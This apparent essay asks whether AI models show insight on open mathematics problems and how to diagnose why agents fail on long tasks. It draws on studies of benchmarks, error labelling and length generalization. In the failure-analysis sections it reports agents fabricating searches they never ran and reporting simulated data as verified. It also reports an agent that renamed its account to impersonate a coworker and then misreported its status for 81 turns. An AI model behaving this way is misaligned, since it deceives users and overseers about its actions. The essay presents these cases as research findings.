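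Solving an open problem does not prove insight, because the model may have recalled an obscure method, or searched widely and let a checker discard its mistakes. People have already mistaken existing solutions for new ones. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder reported that it had instead found solutions already in the literature. Something similar happened in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. Scientific American reported that an old version of one contributor's website contained a partial proof of his problem.

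A familiar method may solve a problem even when no solution has been published. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Before he drew up his list, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of the same calibre.

One of these was the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number cannot grow like n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that have about n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the extra factor n^δ is only about 1.2 for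 a million points, but it grows without limit as points are added.

Nine mathematicians examined the proof and published a companion paper. One of them explains that the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use. The problem was famous, so lack of interest doesn't explain why nobody had done this before. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. The methods were in the literature, but the idea of applying them to this problem was not, and no known procedure would have produced it. That counts as insight by the definition used here, although this kind of insight favours a system that has read very widely.

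### A new idea in a short proof

Problem 548 is harder to explain by recall. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that if n is at least k, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the whole conjecture.

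Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. Put the n points in some order and count how many of them have a link to the first point. Then add up these counts over all n! possible orders. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and each link has two ends, so a graph with m links gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows, by building up the tree step by step, that a graph without the tree can have a total of at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

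2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more links than this must contain the tree.

Counting in two ways is an old technique, so the new part is the choice of what to count. As with the engineer's puzzle, almost all of the difficulty was in finding the idea. Astra's one successful attempt took 20 hours, yet the argument fits in a paragraph. Specialists may still find something close to it in an older paper. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

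The repeated solutions to problems 74 and 126 are also evidence against simple recall. Astra found three distinct arguments for each problem, whereas a model recalling one obscure method would probably use it each time. The three arguments for problem 126 gave results of different strength.

### Search with a reliable checker

Wide search is most justified when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said Claude Fable 5 had found. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse it. To check a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and show, for instance, that the map sends two different points to the same place. A search could therefore produce thousands of wrong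 candidates and waste only computing time.

The Erdős tests also give the model a checker, because it can run Lean any number of times during an attempt. This lets the model succeed even if most of the arguments it tries are wrong, but it can't fully explain the success. There are far too many possible proofs to try them all, as one could with the thousand-combination lock, so the model must propose arguments that have a reasonable chance of working. The final unit-distance proof did not depend on Lean, since the formal version came later, and the olympiad systems of 2025 wrote proofs for human graders.

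People can also act as a checker when they select which results to announce. Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, warns that companies announce successes and not failures, and that outsiders cannot see how much people guided the search. Choosing the problem may also have been a large part of the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* relays a claim by Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's August results within a day, without internet access or specific prompts. If so, other models could already find these ideas, but nobody had given them the problems. However, Claude Fable had an advantage because OpenAI's announcement had already shown which problems a model could solve.

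In the published cases, recall accounts for some early claims and probably for many solutions to neglected problems. But Problem 548 and the unit-distance proof are good evidence that models can also find ideas that experts had missed. How often they do so without a checker is much less certain.

### Problems without a checker

These explanations imply different results in fields where no program can check the answer. If a model succeeds by recalling published methods, it should still be useful there, because a person can compare its answer with the source, but it will fail when nobody has published a suitable method. If it finds new ideas, some of that ability should carry over, although someone must still catch its mistakes. If it searches through many attempts, it loses most of the benefit, because no program can pick out the correct ones.

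Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts and writes a convincing wrong one in the other 99%. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a perfect checker would identify. Without a checker, the user receives about three correct proofs mixed in with 297 wrong ones. If referees mistakenly accept 5% of the wrong proofs, they will pass about 15 wrong proofs along with the three correct ones.

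In First Proof, models write proofs in ordinary language and experts grade them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems in the first round, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of their proofs cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation.

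The second round was more orderly. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This is good evidence that models can find research-level arguments without Lean, although these problems already had short proofs and open problems may not have them. Two or three experts had to judge each submission, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new system.

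The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts shows that a slip can also ruin a result that depends on a good idea. Lean would have caught the invalid step if the proof had been formalized. In fields without an equivalent, users must rely on slower and less reliable checks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a related objection in eWeek's account of the August results, arguing that mathematics provides right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice material, while cancer research, military strategy and most everyday decisions do not.

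Litt has written that in his own mathematical research, finding the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. Lean can check a lemma's proof, but not whether the lemma is worth proving. Litt and his colleagues have proposed a test for AI-generated conjectures. To pass, a conjecture must come from the system without human steering, be precise enough to state, and be interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. By his account, no major conjecture has passed yet.

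## Working out why a long attempt failed

Experiments can isolate one kind of difficulty at a time, using running sums to study long sequences of easy steps and open conjectures to study rare insight. An agent that fails at a day-long real task has often faced both, and the last error in its record seldom shows which one caused the failure. The person responsible for the agent can learn more by rerunning the task and changing one thing at a time.

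She should first check that the agent itself failed. An agent works inside a harness, the software that carries out its commands, stores its notes and decides when to stop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. The harness can also cause failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 184 published failures for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent for all 25.

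### Running the task again

If the agent did fail, she can run the same task perhaps ten times. For a single task with independent runs, pass@k and all-k success both depend only on the success rate per run, so she only needs to count the successes. Comparing the two is more useful over a set of tasks, because it separates agents that fail by chance, like agent A, from agents that always fail on the same tasks, like agent B.

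If an agent succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others, that suggests the failures are slips, since the agent can evidently find the method. Ten failures in ten runs suggest that it lacks a necessary idea. It also helps to note where each run went wrong, because slips tend to occur in different places, while an agent without the idea usually gets stuck at the same point.

Ten failed runs are weaker evidence than they look. An agent with a 26% chance of success would fail all ten about one time in twenty. Slips alone can also cause ten failures if the task is long enough. An agent that moves each table correctly 98.3% of the time would complete a 400-table migration only about once in 1,000 runs, but it would fail at different tables in different runs.

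The opposite mistake is to run the task so often that a missing idea looks like a slip. If an agent has a 2% chance of finding the idea behind the engineer's puzzle, it will probably fail all of its first ten runs, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. One success in 100 runs doesn't mean that the other 99 failed because of slips. Whether the idea counts as missing depends on how many times the user can run the task.

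### Supplying the method

Next, she gives the agent the method in a sentence or two and repeats the runs, as in the hint test for people. A large rise in success suggests the agent was missing the method. If the success rate doesn't change, the agent either already had the method, as the models did with Tower of Hanoi, or couldn't use it.

A systematic misreading of the task produces the same pattern as a missing idea. If the agent takes "customer number" to mean the customer's account number, for example, it fails the migration every time, and a plan that specifies the right number fixes the problem even though the agent needed no new idea. To tell the two apart, she can run the agent ten more times with fuller instructions that still leave out the method. If these runs succeed, the agent had misread the task. She should also keep the plan short, because a detailed plan divides the work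 into small parts and makes decisions for the agent, which can raise success even when the agent already knew the method.

### Finding the first error that the agent never repaired

Most long records contain errors that the agent corrected. The important error is the first one that it never corrected and that led to the failure. If the agent does the same kind of step correctly elsewhere, the error was probably a slip. If it makes the same error wherever the step occurs, it has misread something or lacks a fact. If the record has no clear error, only a series of sensible approaches that don't work, this suggests that the agent lacked an idea it needed.

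Someone reading through a failed run can easily pick too late a step as the first error, because an error's consequences may appear long after it. For 88 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the step they judged to be the first error with the step human annotators had marked as decisive. The two matched in 40 runs, and the researchers' step was earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it was earlier, the agent's plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the step the annotators had marked.

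### Restarting just before the error

To test her reading of the record, she restores the files and the conversation to their state just before the error, corrects anything in them that is already wrong, and lets the agent continue, perhaps five times. If the error was a slip, most restarts will avoid it. If the agent keeps making the same error, it has a misunderstanding or a gap that the correction did not fix.

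She should count how many restarts get past the error, because the number that finish the task can be misleading. A later restart has less work left, so it is more likely to finish regardless of what caused the original failure. In the migration, an agent that completes all forty tables half the time would complete the last ten 84% of the time.

Some damage also survives a restart. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not correct the account's name.

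### A worked example

Suppose an agent works on the slow report, the invented task in which it must find out why a report runs slowly and then rewrite fifteen database queries. The counts below are also invented.

| Version of the task | Successful runs | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 of 10 | 7 never found the cause, 2 found it but got a query wrong |
| Fuller instructions, without the cause | 1 of 10 | 8 never found the cause, 1 got a query wrong |
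| Cause supplied | 6 of 10 | 4 got a query wrong, each a different one |

She then restarts each of the last four failures five times from just before the faulty query, and the agent writes the query correctly in 19 of the 20 restarts.

The main problem is finding the cause. Giving the system the cause as a hint raised success from one run in ten to six in ten, and a gap that large in the hint's favour would occur only about 3% of the time if the hint made no difference. Fuller instructions didn't help, so the system probably didn't misread the task. The four remaining failures look like slips, because they occurred in different queries and almost every restart got past them.

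The counts also show that supplying the cause helps more than perfect execution would. The agent found the cause in three of its first ten runs, so perfect execution would raise its success rate to only about 30%, while supplying the cause raises it to about 60%. She may not need either remedy, because she can easily recognise a faster report and could keep the best of ten attempts. If the agent finds the cause 30% of the time and then finishes 60% of the time, a single run succeeds 18% of the time, and ten runs include at least one success 86% of the time.

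### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

Slips and missing ideas don't cover every cause. A METR researcher has proposed five explanations for why agents do worse on longer tasks:

- Longer tasks need more judgement. A one-minute programming task may ask for a ten-line function, but an eight-hour one involves choices of design that are hard to score.
- They need narrower expertise, such as knowing how to approach a particular problem in cryptography. The researcher doubts that this explains much on METR's own tasks, since models know the relevant fields well, but thinks it may matter more in other work.
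- They give chance errors more opportunities to occur.
- They take the agent into unfamiliar territory. It may drift because its training contained few records as long, or because it has begun to imitate its own mistakes (self-conditioning).
- They require the agent to manage its time and other resources. Models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with an approach that is failing.

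A detailed plan could raise success under any of the five explanations, so improvement after adding a plan doesn't show which one is right. More specific changes can distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Describe what a good result looks like | Graders rate the finished work higher |
| Narrow expertise | Supply a manual or reference, but no plan | Runs get past the point where they all stopped |
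| Chance errors | Nothing; restart before the error | Most restarts get past it |
| Drift or self-conditioning | Keep the files, but replace the history with a short, correct summary | Fewer errors from the same point onward |
| Time management | Show the remaining time and set a limit for each approach | The agent abandons failing approaches sooner |

Replacing the history doesn't show whether the problem was the record's length or the mistakes in it. To find out, she would have to correct the mistakes without shortening the record, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum.

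### Whether longer attempts fail less consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions to measure how much their errors vary. They divide error into bias, which reflects the model's average behaviour, and variance, which reflects how much individual runs depart from that average:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. In a coding task, each test either passes or fails. If a run passes a given test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). When variance and error are each summed over many tests, their ratio is the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed. This would be 50% for agent A and zero for agent B.

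The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questions, though not every model on every set. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Longer runs were less consistent even when the team compared runs on the same question or repair, so the rise wasn't only due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning. These longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

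This suggests that failures in longer attempts are more often ones that another attempt would avoid, but Hägele and colleagues did not test why. A model that switches between answers may write more as a result, so length may be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. When the team allowed models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The models date from 2025, and the study measures length by how much a model wrote or did, which may differ from how long a person would need. The trend also doesn't show that most failures are slips, since in most of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed.

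As expected, when the team averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. Like voting in the million-move puzzle, averaging reduced only the chance errors.

### HORIZON's failures in four settings

Most studies of real agents start from the records of failed runs instead of rerunning them with something changed. The largest considered here is *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, in which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark called HORIZON. For websites and the command line, they took tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved and lengthened them by inserting steps or combining tasks. Since the agents could do the original tasks, new failures should come from what the longer versions added.

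The team collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. A language model then assigned each failure to one of seven categories.

| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Next largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment, 11.3% |
| Command line | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions, 25.9% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
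| Simulated robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | All others together, 5.1% |

An "environment" failure means that something in the agent's surroundings changed or went wrong, or that the agent didn't notice a change. The causes also depended on the model. On command-line tasks, GPT-5-mini failed mostly because of planning errors (57.7%) and memory limits (24.6%), while Claude failed mostly because of environment problems (44.3%) and misunderstood instructions (23.4%).

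The figure for robot arms is less informative than it looks, because the agent had to write the whole plan in advance and a simulator then carried it out, so almost any mistake by the agent would be a mistake in the plan. The success rates are more informative: GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41% at the next level. If that level only required completing two of the shortest tasks, with independent mistakes, the success rate would be about 86%. Combining the tasks evidently added another difficulty, such as having to put down one cube before picking up another.

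The label "planning error" is also too broad to separate slips from missing ideas. It covers an agent that forgets to sort answers by votes before naming the most popular one, and an agent that deletes a database backup before it finishes moving the data. Either agent might do better on a second attempt or make the same mistake every time.

Two experts independently labelled 40 of the failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's labels agreed with one expert's at 0.84, so the model may have matched that person's habits more closely than another expert would. The 40 checked cases are only 2% of the failures.

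The published figures don't fully agree with one another. Planning errors make up 51% of all failures if the figures are added up by setting, but 57% if they are added up for the two models. The paper's conclusion calls catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context, one of the dominant problems, but by the paper's own figures it could account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

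### Desktop work and lost information

*OSWorld 2.0* tests newer models on 108 desktop tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points. It therefore earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. A typical failure involved more than an isolated mistake, although a single early error can make the agent lose points at many later checks.

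From reading the records, the team describes five types of failure:

- Agents miss information, or guess when they should ask the user. In one task, a chat message changes the rules for purchases while the agent is working, and the agent keeps following the old rules.
- They act too late. An agent sees the button that closes a moving pop-up, but by the time it clicks, the button is somewhere else.
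- They lack knowledge of a specialised program or file format. An agent builds a plausible bracket from an engineering drawing but gets the exact geometry wrong.
- They don't check the result, or they notice a problem and submit the work anyway.
- They lose details that they gathered earlier, such as the exact amounts for an expense claim.

The team gives no counts for these types, but for three models it separately labeled whether each run handled a particular challenge, failed because of it, or never faced it. The last label prevents a common error in diagnosis, since a run that fails before the agent opens the tutorial doesn't show whether the agent can follow one. The agents were weakest where they had to infer unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicts between sources or respond to changes.

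They also spent little effort on their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. This figure comes from one run of each model on each task, so it describes what the agents did but doesn't show that more repair would have helped.

### Where errors enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors from their origin to the final failure in 95 runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the first important error typically came 18% of the way through. Of all 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search the agent never ran. In another 11%, the agent misread or ignored an observation.

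In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so they soon hit the same problem again.

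A restart that restored the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. The team made these judgements from the records and did not rerun the agents to test them.

Claude, Anthropic's model, did all the labelling, with a separate instance for each run. The team has no figures for how well Claude's labels agree with those of human annotators, and it expects that a human check might change some of the error-type labels.

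### Which causes dominate in which settings

Slips cause most failures when the agent has a complete method and every step is easy, as in the running sum. In programming contests, faulty ideas matter more, and medallists found more logic errors in a model's failed programs than in those of comparable people. In everyday agent work, most recorded failures seem to fall between the two. The agent makes a poor decision or misses a fact, often early, and then doesn't correct it. The mistake is usually a bad plan on websites and in databases, lost or outdated information on the desktop, and a wrong decision or invented fact that the others accept in teams of agents. The cause of command-line failures varies more from model to model.

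The records contain little sign of agents failing for lack of an idea, but this is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Neither HORIZON's seven categories nor the seven kinds of error that Wang, Wen and colleagues used include a missing idea, so a judge would probably have to label such a failure a planning error or a wrong decision. HORIZON also builds many of its longer tasks from ones that a model could already solve, which makes a missing idea less likely.

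Having models assign the labels mainly makes the exact share of failures in each category less reliable, especially where categories overlap. A human expert could relabel many of HORIZON's "planning" failures as "false assumptions" based on the same agent behavior. The success rates don't depend on these labels, and neither do the content-filter crashes, which a text search found. The finding that errors enter early has some independent support, since the step Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs. Even with perfect labels, it would take more runs to learn whether an agent would make the same wrong decision again, because a single record can only show that the agent made it once.

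## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones

A clean test of whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones changes only the number of steps, not the kind. For example, an agent might practise on migrations of two tables and then have to migrate forty. But if two of the forty tables refer to each other, so that neither can be moved first, the job includes a kind of step that the practice jobs didn't. The agent might then fail because it lacks a method for that step rather than because the job is longer.

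As the number of steps in a task grows, other demands usually grow too. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of actions a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information between steps. By the fortieth table, an agent has taken more actions, has a longer record to read, and has more earlier decisions to stay consistent with.

### Larger puzzles described as harder ones

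Length generalization is the ability to solve problems longer than those seen in training. Early studies often described it as progress from easy problems to hard ones. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can run for extra rounds on a new problem. In one task, the network is given a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 25 to 35% of 40-digit strings without extra rounds. With extra rounds, accuracy on longer strings rose above 90%. Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved about half of 13-by-13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra rounds.

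Both results concern length, because a longer string follows the same rule and a larger maze is still made of corridors and dead ends. A network that has learned the rule only has to apply it more times.

The team's chess puzzles differ in that the board never changes size and the network only had to give the next move. The team trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 on an Elo-type scale and tested on higher-rated ones, where extra rounds brought only modest gains. The team acknowledged that a puzzle's rating may be a poor guide to the computation it requires. A high rating might instead mean that the right move is hard to notice. *DART* (2026) still follows the older usage and describes making problems harder by enlarging them or by giving less information in the problem statement.

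### Shortcuts that only work on short tasks

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a problem's length as the number of changes the solver has to apply to a starting state, such as a coin lying heads up. The team trained language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters to determine whether a string of 10 to 21 bits contains an odd number of ones. The models were nearly perfect at those lengths but failed on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

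A further test suggested why. The team fixed every string at 30 bits and trained the models on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. The models had apparently learned to count all the ones at once and match the total to an answer, rather than read along the string and switch between odd and even at each one. Matching totals to answers works only for totals the models have seen.

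An agent can score perfectly on short tasks by using a method that does not extend to long ones. In a migration with only two tables, for example, any reference from one table to another must point to the other table. An agent could learn that rule without reading which table a reference names, and it would then fail on migrations with three or more tables.

Training the models to write out every step did not solve the problem, because on longer strings they made mistakes even in the early steps. Putting a few short worked examples in a large model's prompt worked much better, and the model could follow up to 20 coin flips with considerable accuracy. When the team combined such examples with further training, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant throughout the run. Success then falls only as fast as the pⁿ formula predicts, which means the remaining errors are slips.

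Anil and colleagues also found that the number of dependent steps matters more than the total number of steps. Models could handle programs with more lines than any in training, as long as the longest chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training. By this measure, a task with forty unlinked tables is no longer than a task with one. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee of how long the training examples need to be, and that length depends on how complex the underlying rule is.

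### Borrowing length from a related task

Training on long examples of related tasks can help a model do longer versions of the original task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They also trained some of the models on two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where a carry occurs. Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits, while models trained on all three tasks could often add numbers of up to 32 digits. Training on copying the first of two long numbers did not help, so long inputs alone were not enough.

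Transfer varied considerably between models that differed only in their random starting values. It worked best when the longer task's examples were no more than about twice as long as the shorter task's. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. Training on related tasks had extended the lengths the models could handle, but it had not taught them a procedure that works at any length.

For the migration, a supervisor could combine two-table jobs with a longer related exercise that a program can grade, such as listing the references among eight tables. On this evidence, she shouldn't expect the agent to handle many more than eight tables afterwards.

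### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) make long examples by linking short school mathematics problems, using the answer to each in the next. In their example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy the wallet determines the number of pages in a letter.

They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nobody had to mark the intermediate ones. They trained the model in stages, from single problems to chains of five, and tested it on chains of up to eight. The table shows the share of chains each version of the model solved.

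| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Stages up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Stages up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

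The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% (0.828²) of the two-problem chains. It solved 35.1%, about half as many. Practice on single problems left the ratio of actual to expected accuracy at about one half, whereas training in stages on chains of up to five problems raised it to 79%. The staged training raised accuracy on single problems by only three percentage points, so most of the gain came from a skill that single problems don't use. Motwani and colleagues identify that skill as keeping track of intermediate results.

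Part of the loss may simply come from the unusual wording and numbers that chaining produces. One could test this by giving the model the second problem with the correct number already filled in.

Training in stages, starting with short chains, helps because rewards on long chains are rare. A model that gets each problem right half the time completes a chain of ten problems about once in 1,000 attempts, so nearly all its attempts receive no reward. In a simplified model of learning, the number of attempts needed for a useful update provably grows exponentially with the chain's length when training starts at full length, but only in proportion to the length when training is done in stages.

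The staged model also improved on chains longer than any in training, but the gains were small, reaching 3.5% at six problems. It still did better than the original model when each had 128 attempts per chain, which Motwani and colleagues take as proof of a new capability. The advantage may partly reflect better reliability, because a model that can solve a chain but succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time.

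The staged model also improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, while ordinary training on single problems raised the score to 6.9%. These contest problems are longer as well as harder, so the gain might come from better tracking of intermediate results rather than a new ability to find ideas.

### Agents that practise on short jobs

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a clean test with agents. Its agents process data tables in workflows of 4, 8 or 16 steps, where a step might sort or filter rows. At each step the agent sees every table produced so far and two possible commands, and must issue the one that comes next in the workflow. Software rejects wrong commands without changing any table, and the agent may make up to twice as many calls as there are steps.

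A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on four-step workflows, completed all 20 test workflows of that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps, and none of 20 with sixteen. A copy trained on sixteen-step workflows completed 17 of the 20 sixteen-step tests, so a model of this size can learn to complete workflows that long.

Accumulated errors do not explain the failure. The team also restored the correct state before every step and asked the model only for the next command. After the fourth step of the sixteen-step workflows, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two commands would. When the team hid the contents of every table not needed for the next step, the figure rose to 98.3%, and the model completed 18 of 20 workflows. The model failed because it could not identify the next command from the full display.

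Hiding the other tables also gives away part of the answer, because the evaluator has to know the correct next step to choose what to hide. In a separate check, the team told the model which table it needed. The model then completed 7 of 20 workflows with everything visible and 19 of 20 with the other tables' contents hidden. Showing only the two newest tables, a rule that does not depend on the answer, led to at most 4 of 20 completed.

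The amount of text does not seem to be the main problem either. Adding eight large irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the length of the prompt, but the number of completed workflows only fell from 8 to 7 out of 20. Tables from the same workflow may be more distracting because each was relevant at some point. For the migration, a harness that displays only the information required for the next table might therefore help more than extra practice, provided that it can identify that information.

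### What short tasks can teach

An agent can get better at long tasks by making fewer errors per step, keeping better track of the current state, or noticing and repairing more of its errors. Of these, short tasks are best suited to improving accuracy per step, because a supervisor can check steps in every attempt. If slips are the only reason the agent fails at long tasks, improving accuracy per step is enough.

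But a model with higher accuracy per step can complete fewer tasks. Nie and colleagues also trained a larger model on ScienceWorld, a simulator of science experiments. After training on workflows of mixed lengths, the model chose the same action as the reference solution 81.6% of the time but completed only 27 of 90 runs. After training on short workflows, it matched the reference 69.8% of the time and completed 46 runs. With the short training, it completed 26 of 30 short runs but only 5 of 30 long ones. The long workflows involved different kinds of experiment, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

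Training on single steps cannot teach an agent to keep track of state, because there is nothing to carry forward. Training on two linked steps can teach some of this skill, but in Motwani and colleagues' experiment it taught much less than longer chains required. Training on chains of up to two problems raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 6.3%. The trained model would have solved 47% of the five-problem chains if its errors had been independent.

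Repairing errors is harder to practise on short tasks. If a system slips on 1.7% of tables, about 3% of two-table jobs contain a slip, compared with half of forty-table jobs. A trainer can plant errors in short jobs, but a two-table job can't include errors that come to light only much later, such as a wrong customer number in the third table that causes the database to reject an invoice in the thirtieth.

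An agent can handle some errors without being trained on examples of them. Nie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on correct examples only, then inserted a rejected command after the fourth of sixteen steps. The model still completed all 50 workflows. Since the rejected command had changed nothing, the model only had to continue, which is much easier than finding and undoing damage.

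Dang, Just and Jia (2026) provide evidence from more realistic work in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained four versions of a model to imitate records of a stronger model working at the command line, cutting off each record after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. With eight attempts at each test task, the versions succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times, respectively. The 4,000-token version tended to stop too early, and the 16,000-token version took more steps in its successful runs than the 12,000-token version did.

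Successes that included recovery from an error rose from 61 with the shortest pieces to 83 with the longest. Dang and colleagues conclude that longer records strengthen recovery. But successes without such an error rose proportionally more, from 17 to 27, so the share of successes that included a recovery fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. The longer records seem to have improved the model generally rather than its ability to repair errors. They also gave it more text to learn from, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of quantity.

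The best results came from training on short pieces first and then adding only the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability. This raised successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126, and using half of the long material still gave 122. A supervisor may therefore need some long examples, but far fewer than short ones.

### Whether a time horizon can become unlimited

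Some forecasters argue that AI systems must eventually reach an unlimited time horizon. If a future system can do any task people can do, however long, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon is unlimited. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals always stays finite, so growth must at some point become faster than that.

Any remaining chance of an unrecoverable error still keeps the horizon finite. If one such error occurs per million steps on average, the 80% horizon is about 223,000 steps, or eleven years of full-time work at six minutes per step. On longer tasks, the chance of success keeps falling towards zero.

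Which side is right depends on what limits the system. Suppose an agent cannot do 1% of steps, and developers close these gaps at a steady pace. The table compares an agent that never slips with one that makes an unrecoverable slip once in 10,000 steps. Each step again takes a person six minutes.

| Steps the agent cannot do | 50% horizon without slips | 50% horizon with slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 hours | 7 hours |
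| 0.75% | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.5% | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| 0.25% | 28 hours | 27 hours |
| None | Unlimited | 693 hours |

The horizon grows at an accelerating rate while missing abilities or ideas are the main limit, as the argument for unlimited horizons predicts. Once those gaps are closed, slips limit the horizon, and it grows further only if the agent makes fewer of them or repairs more. The acceleration also depends on the gaps closing completely. If developers instead kept halving the share of impossible steps, the horizon would keep doubling but never become unlimited.

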